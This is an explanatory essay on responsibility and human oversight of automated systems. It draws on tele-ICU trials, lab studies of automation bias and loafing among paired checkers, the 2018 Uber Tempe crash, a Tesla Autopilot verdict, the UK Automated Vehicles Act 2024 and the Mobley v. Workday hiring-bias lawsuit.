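A second Brazilian trial, TELESCOPE 2, ran in 25 units from January 2024 and was due to finish collecting data in January 2026. Every unit began without the remote service and received it at a randomly assigned time. *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices in intensive care* (Pereira, Barbeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger remote team that includes nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists, with daily meetings about the patients most likely to get worse. Dos Santos and colleagues, who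 published the analysis plan in October 2026, suspect that the first trial relied too heavily on the intensivist alone. But staff on site still have to approve every intervention, so TELESCOPE 2 will not show whether giving the remote team authority makes a difference.

A Japanese study from 2026, *Effectiveness and Cost Analysis of Implementation of Tele-ICU*, covers 26,684 patients in one university's hospitals. Mortality, complications and costs were lower after the tele-ICU service began. The study accounted for the pre-existing trend, which makes it stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it was not randomised.

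### Intensivists in the building at night

Remote teams seem to help most at night, when fewer doctors are around and an extra one may have more to add. In Lilly's Massachusetts study, the odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.33 for patients who arrived after 8 p.m. and 0.79 for those who arrived during the day. In the unit that the St. Louis centre watched, hospital mortality fell from 8.8 to 6.0 per cent among patients admitted at night, but only from 9.5 to 9.0 per cent among the others.

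If so, an intensivist who is in the hospital at night might help even more. Two American datasets suggest that the effect depends on daytime staffing. The first covers 65,752 patients in 49 units in 2009 and 2010, and the second covers about 107,000 patients in Pennsylvania from 2004 to 2006. The table gives the adjusted odds ratio for death with an intensivist in the hospital at night, compared with any other night arrangement.

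| Data | Low-intensity daytime staffing | High-intensity daytime staffing |
|---|---|---|
| 49 units | 0.62 (0.39–0.97) | 1.08 (0.63–1.84) |
| Pennsylvania | 0.83 (0.69–0.99) | 0.97 (0.67–1.39) |

In a unit with low-intensity staffing, the night intensivist may be the first expert to see Ruth. In a unit with high-intensity staffing, an intensivist has already helped plan her care that morning, and the night staff can follow the plan. On this reading, the night intensivist helps the first kind of unit by bringing expertise, and having an intensivist there for more hours adds little once a unit has that expertise by day.

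However, this pattern is based on few units. Only six of the 49 had low-intensity staffing by day and an intensivist at night. In Pennsylvania, the difference between the two kinds of unit could easily be due to chance.

When the researchers also counted residents (doctors in specialist training) as night cover, the odds ratios were 0.42 with low-intensity daytime staffing and 0.47 with high-intensity staffing. Having a doctor at hand may therefore matter more at night than having an intensivist. But this left only 12 units for comparison, and five of those had some other doctor on duty at night.

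Kerlin and colleagues tested night intensivists in a randomised trial, SUNSET-ICU, published in 2013. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the trial took place in an academic medical unit with high-intensity daytime staffing and residents present at all hours. The night intensivists did not improve patients' outcomes, and Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's medical centre, asked in its announcement why hospitals should pay for them. About a third of American academic units already did. This result matches the right-hand column of the table, but it doesn't show whether night intensivists help in units with weaker daytime staffing.

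Kerlin later led *An official American Thoracic Society systematic review* (2017), which covered 18 studies. Medical Xpress' *Nighttime intensivist staffing not linked to ICU mortality* (2017) reports that the main analysis combined the randomised trial with three observational studies and gave an odds ratio for death of 0.99 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.29). Kerlin's team found similar results when they separated units by daytime staffing, which is evidence against the pattern in the table. But the interval includes a 25% reduction in the odds of death, so a benefit in some units remains possible.

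These results help explain how English units manage with the intensivist at home overnight, since the junior physician on site can act and phone for help. Residents were in the unit every night of SUNSET-ICU, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if no doctor were there.

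## Experiments on one or two people checking an automated system

In the Medicare study, the idea that two teams watching one patient might each leave an alarm to the other was only a guess. Psychologists have tested a similar idea in the laboratory by asking people to check a machine either alone or with a partner. They look for social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. For example, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when they are in a group. If people who check AI systems also loaf, a second reviewer adds less safety than a company might expect.

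### One person with an automated aid

A lone checker can also become careless because the machine seems to be doing the work. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced all but six of these events. Those students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, while the students without an aid missed 0.18. The aid also gave six false instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the experimenters had told them the gauges were always right.

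The aid was still worth having. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so these figures do not measure how often a real product would mislead radiologists. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below what people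 achieved without help.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court rulings with an AI assistant. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they followed some that unassisted reviewers avoided, and they generally did better than either the assistant or unassisted people. People followed some wrong advice in both the recent and the older experiments, but how much they followed differed. None of the recent experiments compares one human reviewer with two, and the best evidence on this comes from simulated cockpits and factories.

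### Adding a partner

Skitka also tested whether a crewmate would help. In the test, 48 students did the flying task alone and 96 did it in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons, and the other helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made no fewer errors than the students who worked alone. Overall, crews missed an average of 1.85 out of six events and followed an average of 3.25 out of six false instructions.

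If two students each missed 31 per cent of events (1.85 out of six) independently, together they would miss only about 0.6 of the six. The experiment was large enough to detect a drop of that size. Having to do multiplication may have kept the second student from watching properly. Both students also relied on the same aid, so they were likely to miss the same events.

The evidence from real pilots is more limited. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports that Kathleen Mosier's 2001 study of aircrews found no obvious benefit from a second person. However, Skitka notes that the NASA study of pilots that ran alongside her own had only two-person crews, with no solo pilots for comparison.

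Neither of these studies measured effort, so they could not show whether anyone had loafed. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured it in 36 people, nearly all students, who ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three tasks was to check an automated system's diagnoses by clicking through to the raw data. Half believed that a partner at the next workstation shared this task and that only the pair's joint result would count.

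On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner each checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, 13 more than a lone person, but that difference could be due to chance. Two people working independently, each as diligent as a lone checker, would have covered about 137, so loafing roughly halved the expected gain. The gap between individuals also widened during the session, as lone checkers did slightly more and partners slightly less. The automated system never failed in this experiment, so these figures measure effort, not missed errors.

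Later experiments did include failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people who shared the checking found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. But when people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as lone checkers, and the pairs gained an advantage. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had reported a similar but partial effect of expected feedback among 46 participants. A company can therefore keep two reviewers and still hold each one accountable for what they miss.

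### Partners who did not loaf

Some pairs stay careful even without individual feedback. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), 60 people searched 320 noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. Some worked alone. The others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two and could not see their partner's marks. They spent as much time on each image, and looked at as much of it, as the people working alone.

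Lone inspectors found 39.8 per cent of the letters and pairs found 70.9 per cent. Two inspectors working independently would be expected to find about 64 per cent between them, so there is no sign that sharing the job made the pairs miss more letters. The pairs raised more false alarms than lone inspectors, 3.0 against 1.6 over the 320 images.

Like the partners in the chemical plant, the inspectors knew that only their team's result would count, so knowing this is not enough to make people loaf. Perhaps the difficulty of the search helped, since people tend to loaf less when they think their contribution is needed. The hidden marks may also have mattered. In a second experiment, the second inspector could see the first one's marks and searched for less time, but those teams still found more letters than people working alone.

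*Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining separate judgments from people and an AI was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

Seeing a partner's work seems to do the most harm when the partner is nearly always right. In an earlier experiment that Cymek cites, people checking a document for errors spent less time and missed more if a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not if the first checker was less reliable. A highly reliable AI system may have the same effect on its human reviewer.

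In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested this by asking 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards, which took about 90 minutes. Half worked alone, and half received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks were perfect for three-quarters of the session, and then five defects went unmarked. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for students working after the robot.

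Both groups uncovered about the same share of each board and spent about the same time on it. The students working after the robot apparently looked at the defects without taking them in. A manager who tracks how long reviewers spend or which files they open would not notice this.

The robot's marks still made the inspection better overall. They covered 91 of the 96 defects, and the students' own finds would bring the total to about 94. People working alone found about 77.

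Telling people to be careful has mixed results. Skitka's students followed an average of 3.84 false instructions after normal training and 3.31 after training in which they were told they must verify all of the aid's output, a difference that could be due to chance. Explaining the errors people typically make with automated aids reduced the average to 2.59. The insurer in the earlier example relied on the weaker method when it told its claims staff to check the original letters.

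The evidence on accountability is mixed too. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. They made more errors with an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time than with one that was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters made accountable. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues using airline-style cockpits, making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

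All of these tasks were short, and nobody got hurt if a participant missed something. Most participants were students, and in several experiments the partner or the robot's inspection was fake. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. People may try harder in a laboratory because they know someone is watching, but they may also care less about an imaginary chemical plant than an operator does about a real one. *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, a news article from the publisher Frontiers that Robohub republished, quotes Cymek as saying that researchers need to test skilled workers in their normal jobs to find out how large the problem is.

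### How careless two checkers can be before one does better

Suppose a lone checker catches a share *p* of errors, and each of *n* checkers in a team catches a share *q*. If the team members' misses are independent, the team misses (1 − *q*)ⁿ of the errors, while the lone checker misses 1 − *p*. Two checkers therefore catch more errors than one if *q* is above 1 − √(1 − *p*).

The students who inspected circuit boards alone caught about 80 per cent of the defects. With *p* = 0.80, the break-even value of *q* is 1 − √0.20, or about 0.55. If each member of a pair caught 56 per cent, the pair would still do slightly better than one person working alone. A smaller drop cancels the gain when the lone checker is very good. At *p* = 0.99, the break-even value is 0.90, so the gain disappears if each person's detection rate falls from 99 to 90 per cent.

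By this calculation, the pairs in Cymek's 2018 experiments should have done better than they did. A 25 per cent loss would lower each person's detection rate from 80 to 60 per cent, and two independent checkers at 60 per cent would together catch 84 per cent of failures. For pairs to have no advantage over lone checkers, the lone checkers must have caught at least 89 per cent of the failures, or the partners must have tended to miss the same ones.

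People have more opportunity to loaf in larger teams. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Sagan, who was writing about nuclear security forces. He found that if loafing lowers each person's reliability by about 15 per cent with each addition to the team, teams of two or three do better than one person but larger teams eventually do worse. The table shows a version of this calculation in which a lone checker catches 80 per cent of the visible errors and everyone's rate falls by 15 percentage points for each person added. The last column also assumes that 10 per cent of errors are invisible to every checker.

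| Checkers | Share each one catches | Team misses, all errors visible | Team misses, 10% of errors invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 65% | 12% | 21% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 21% |
| 4 | 35% | 18% | 26% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 39% |

If *c* is the share of errors that nobody can see, the team misses a share *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ of all errors. Adding checkers shrinks only the second term, so even a hundred perfectly diligent people would miss the 10 per cent of errors that nobody can see.

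When every checker depends on the same incomplete information, none of them can detect the errors it hides. Suppose the insurer hires a second claims handler but gives both only the AI's summaries. Neither can notice that a summary left out the customer's stay in hospital. If 10 per cent of errors are hidden in this way and each handler independently catches 60 per cent of the rest, together they miss about 24 per cent of all errors. One handler who has the original letters, and enough time to read them, might miss only 20 per cent.

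Errors can also overlap and still sometimes be noticed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with advice from two AI systems. When a team's first answer was right, the advice misled it 1.7 per cent of the time, but this rose to more than 10 per cent when both systems agreed on a wrong answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one (about 74 per cent compared with 71 in a task about income), but five gave no further benefit. These studies tested AI advisers, not human reviewers, but human reviewers with the same training and documents could also make overlapping errors.

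The formula also assumes that either checker can act alone. If two checkers each catch 80 per cent of errors but must agree before stopping the system, they stop it for only 64 per cent of errors, compared with 80 per cent for one checker with the authority to stop it. If either can stop it, they do so for 96 per cent of errors but also raise more false alarms.

A second reviewer is therefore worth paying for if both handlers read the letters, record their decisions separately and get feedback on their own mistakes, and if either can delay a refusal. If the insurer can afford only two people who skim the same summaries and each assume the other is paying attention, it would do better to make one of them accountable and give that person the letters, enough time and the power to overrule the machine.

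## Self-driving cars: the Tempe crash and the British rule of one answerable company

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when a car that was driving itself struck and killed her. Uber was testing the car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. One employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. *Uber’s Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (Streetsblog California, 2019) identified the employee as Rafaela Vasquez, 44.

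Uber made Vasquez responsible for stopping the car and gave her the authority to do it, since the system switched off as soon as she braked or steered. She looks like the single accountable checker the insurer in the earlier example might choose, but she controlled much less than the job suggests.

### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The timeline comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

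| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, soon predicted to stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
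| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company's training course prepared operators for such pedestrians.

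Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake hard for no reason. If avoiding a crash needed harder braking than Uber allowed, the system waited a second without alerting the operator. If the crash was still unavoidable after that, the system slowed the car only gradually, even though hard braking would have softened the impact. Uber relied on the operator to intervene.

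Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But in a British test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

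### What Vasquez, Uber and Arizona did

Vasquez spent 34 per cent of her driving time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no such activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

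Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. In the NTSB's view, this removed a layer of safety. The laboratory experiments suggest that a second person might have added less safety than expected, especially if busy with a laptop. Still, a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed that the operator was watching a television show.

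A camera in the car also faced the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they checked between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, so it knew operators were getting distracted. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager.

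Arizona required almost nothing of companies testing self-driving cars. On 1 March 2018, its governor ordered companies that tested cars with nobody inside to file a written statement that the cars met a few basic conditions. Uber was exempt and filed nothing because it always had someone, such as Vasquez, in the car.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against inattention. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs.

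Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In 2019, a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses this as a metaphor for how the nearest human can take the blame for an accident with an automated system, despite having had little control over it, while the system and its makers escape blame. Ryan and colleagues' "liability sink" is a similar idea.

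Vasquez only partly fits the description. She could do very little in the last second, but she deserved some of the blame because she chose to stream a show and could have prevented the crash by acting a few seconds earlier.

But Uber had given Vasquez a job that people do badly. The NTSB found that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and get worse at it when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Automation bias, which the cockpit experiments measured over much shorter sessions, was a predictable risk.

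Vasquez also had much less authority than an intensivist. She could stop the car, but she could not turn the Volvo's emergency braking back on, change the one-second delay or bring back the second operator. Ruth's intensivist would be in the same position if the hospital let a machine choose her treatment, disconnected most of its alarms, sent the nurse away and told him to watch all night in case something went wrong. If Ruth died while he was looking at a phone, he would be at fault, but punishing him would not restore the safeguards the hospital had removed.

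Only Uber could make most of the later improvements. It removed the braking delay, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, and limited tests to 25 miles per hour. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The camera gives the driver individual feedback, and such feedback also made people check more carefully in the laboratory. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its newer software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

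At Tempe, Uber made one person answerable for the outcome but itself made most of the decisions that determined it. The crash is therefore not evidence against having one accountable overseer in the intensivist's sense.

### A Florida jury divides the fault

Courts can also divide responsibility after a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

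McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault and that the car had no defect, according to CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla’s Autopilot fatality case*. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 33 per cent of the fault on Tesla and 67 per cent on McGee.

*Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports awards against Tesla of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Tesla was held a third at fault, and these sums are its share of about $129 million in total compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of covering a loss, bringing the amount Tesla owed to about $243 million.

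Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut Tesla's total to about $170 million. Business groups also filed a brief objecting to a legal duty to add safety features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), which listed the appeal as pending in July.

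The jury did not put all the blame on the driver, and damages of this size give carmakers a reason to design for inattentive drivers. But the verdict came more than six years after the crash, whereas an intensivist's responsibility is settled before the patient arrives. Tesla and McGee each had a reason to rely on the other as the last safeguard, and no court could correct that until someone had died.

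### How the British Act assigns responsibility

The UK Parliament tried to settle the question in advance with the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the Act, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to step in. A car that needs someone like Vasquez to watch it cannot qualify, and neither can one with a system like Autopilot. The minister judges each car for particular places and conditions, so a car might qualify on motorways but not in towns. The safety principles for this decision must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

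Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, the company with general responsibility for making sure the car keeps meeting this test. The company must have a good reputation, enough money and the competence to do the job. A public register records its identity. It can be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*.

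If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the minister can order this company to fix the problem, compensate other road users or pay a penalty. The minister can also suspend the car's authorisation while investigating a suspected fault. Injured people will usually claim from an insurer under an earlier law, as CMS explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

The British roles correspond roughly to developer, deployer and user:

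| Role | Answers for |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | How the car drives itself |
| Licensed operator | Detecting and dealing with problems on journeys with nobody in charge inside |
| User-in-charge (the person in the driving seat) | The car's condition, parking, tolls, and taking over when the car asks |

A robotaxi with no driver therefore has two answerable companies, unless one company fills both roles. Suppose the car stops on a level crossing because its software misread a barrier, and the operator's control room staff ignore the alert. The self-driving entity answers for the stop, and the operator answers for the missed alert. Parliament also made it a crime to use a car with nobody in control unless the car is authorised to drive itself and a licensed operator oversees the journey. If someone dies, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

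The person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, and this immunity can continue after she takes over. If the car drifts towards a cyclist and she grabs the wheel half a second before impact, she commits no driving offence unless her own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver. Vasquez, who grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, would not have had this protection, because her car was not authorised and her job was to watch it.

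### Information and investigation

The self-driving entity knows far more about the car than the government does, so Parliament punishes companies' staff most heavily for hiding information. A company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it must provide. If that information would have revealed a heightened risk, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone, individuals can face up to 14 years in prison.

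Ministers can require the company to name an individual who is responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits the basic offence, that person is guilty too unless he or she took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are also guilty if they consented to the offence or knowingly let it happen. In Arizona, by contrast, prosecutors charged the person in the driving seat but nobody who had decided how Uber ran its tests.

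Separate government inspectors will investigate the causes of incidents without deciding who is to blame. They can demand records from anyone, search premises (normally with a warrant) and require the police to let them interview a witness first. Like the NTSB, they can publish facts that point to someone's fault but cannot give an opinion on it.

### Where the Act stood in late 2026

Most of this system was not yet running in September 2026. The government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, which were still a draft. ITS UK supported the draft on behalf of the transport technology industry in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Detailed regulations were also still to come, and Carrilho, writing for Net Zero Compare that September, gave 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

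*UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Wayve and Uber had meanwhile started a supervised autonomous taxi service in London. No cars have been authorised yet, so anyone supervising a self-driving car from the driving seat has no immunity under the Act, just as Vasquez had none in Tempe.

Companies hoped to launch fully driverless services in London by the end of the year. The government issues the permits, but Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that Transport for London had promised guidance on how it would decide but had given no date.

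### Company data and the handover

Critics doubt that regulators can rely on what companies tell them. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless services began there, questioned the operators' safety claims before the London Assembly Transport Committee. The committee also noted that these claims are based on American cities and may not hold on London's more complex roads. It wants companies to present clear plans for sharing data before the city consents.

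The threat of prison is a partial answer because it makes lying risky, but it does less to stop a company from avoiding finding out. Uber recorded its operators but seldom watched the recordings, so it could have answered many questions about their attention truthfully without giving any useful information. Ministers can address this by requiring companies to collect particular data, and they can also require the police and local authorities to report incidents. These powers will help only if the regulations require the right information.

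The handover between car and person is harder to fix. Vasquez's car gave her one alarm, 0.2 seconds before impact. Someone who has spent an hour reading may need time to understand the traffic before they can drive safely. Parliament therefore told ministers to require that the car's request to take over be noticeable, including to disabled people, and leave enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely until then, give another alert when the time runs out, and deal safely with a person who has not responded.

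Even so, immunity normally ends when the handover period does, whether or not the person has taken over. The person stays protected if the car then fails to deal with the situation as safely as the rules require and that failure causes the offence. The Act does not set the length of the handover period. If regulators accept one that is too short, a startled person could again take the blame for a problem the company created.

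A person who claims immunity must also prove that the car was driving itself and that the handover period had not ended. The best evidence will probably be the car's own records. The self-driving entity is likely to hold these, and it may be to blame if the person is not. Ministers can require companies to share such records with public authorities and insurers. To make the immunity dependable, ministers would also need to ensure that the accused person can get the records.

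## One hiring tool and many employers: Mobley v. Workday

The British Act makes one company answer for how a self-driving car drives. When employers in the United States use AI to screen job applicants, each employer answers for its own hiring, even if many use the same software. Derek Mobley says this kind of software helped keep him out of more than 100 jobs. In 2023 he sued the software's developer, Workday, rather than its deployers, the employers that turned him down. His case is the first to broadly challenge the automated decisions behind AI screening tools, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

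### What Workday's tools do

Workday sells employers subscriptions to software that collects and processes job applications. Someone who clicks on a job advertisement lands on a Workday page within the employer's website, creates an account and uploads a CV.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes two tools. One, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to pick out the skills in a job posting and an application, then rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch the tool off or ignore its ratings.

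The two sides disagree about what the other tool, Workday Assessment Connector, does. Mobley alleges that it learns which candidates an employer tends to reject and then recommends fewer people like them. If so, it would recommend fewer older applicants to an employer that had been turning them down. Workday told the court that the connector only links employers to other companies' AI features, but it offered no evidence for this.

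They also disagree about how much influence the tools have. Workday's website advertised software that saves time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In court, Workday said it does not recommend applicants or screen them out.

### What Mobley alleges

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and that every application failed. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there.

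Mobley's main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice screens out a protected group at a higher rate, whether or not anyone intends it to. His own rejections are weak evidence for this. Someone with a 2 per cent chance at each job would have about a 13 per cent chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a computer sent it, but the computer could have been applying a simple rule, such as rejecting applicants without a required certificate. To show disparate impact, Mobley needs data on how the software treated many applicants.

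Workday calls the claims false and says its technology assesses only qualifications, not race, age or disability. That would not rule out disparate impact, because other details can stand in for those traits. A graduation year reveals a person's approximate age, and another plaintiff alleges that the software penalizes applicants for gaps in employment, which are common after serious illness.

An employer is still liable for discrimination when it hands its hiring to someone else. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces federal laws against job discrimination, holds employers liable for their vendors' mistakes. The main legal question in Mobley's case is whether the vendor is liable as well.

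### The 2024 ruling on agents

Workday argued that the federal laws against job discrimination cover employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), the federal judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But the laws also apply to "any agent" of an employer, and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let Workday's tools do part of their traditional job, deciding whom to reject and whom to consider further.

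Lin had asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable. Lin concluded that Congress had closed this gap by extending the law to agents.

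The judge also considered how much control employers have over Workday. An earlier court had refused to hold individual supervisors liable, partly because an employer that has to pay for a supervisor's discrimination will quickly stop it. Mobley's complaint did not suggest that employers had that much control over Workday's tools.

Workday could be liable only if its software took part in the hiring decision instead of mechanically applying the employer's rules. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and rejects the oldest, the maker of the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent.

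Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because it lacked supporting facts, and let the disparate impact claims proceed. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. Lin therefore did not decide whether Workday was anyone's agent or whether its software was biased.

### The collective action and the rulings of 2026

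In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action over age discrimination, which lets people with similar claims join one lawsuit. It covers applicants aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend.

Workday objected that employers use its tools in different ways, so the applicants shared no single policy. Judge Lin replied that the AI system was the common policy, and that whether it disadvantages people over 40 is the same question for all of them. The test at this stage is lenient, and passing it only means that other applicants get a notice inviting them to join. Workday can ask Lin to break up the group once both sides have gathered more evidence.

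Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period. That figure is higher than the number of people AI may have harmed, because it includes rejections in which AI played no part and many people applied more than once.

Lin made three more rulings in 2026:

- In March, she held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, as HR Dive (2026) reports.
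- In June, she let claims under California law go ahead. Under that law, Workday is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, and its liability does not depend on its customers', according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.
- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the March ruling straight away, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

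None of these rulings decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The age claim could still fail for a purely legal reason if a higher court sides with the two appeals courts that exclude applicants.

### A gap too small for one employer to see

Suppose a screening tool leads employers to select 10 per cent of applicants under 40 and 8 per cent of equally qualified applicants over 40. An employer with 100 applicants in each group would expect to select ten younger people and eight older ones. People would reasonably see no cause for alarm in a difference of two.

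The standard error measures how much the difference between the two rates typically varies by chance. With *n* applicants in each group, it is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / *n* + 0.08 × 0.92 / *n*)

For *n* = 100, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, twice the true gap of 2 points. Chance would therefore put the older applicants ahead at more than a quarter of such employers.

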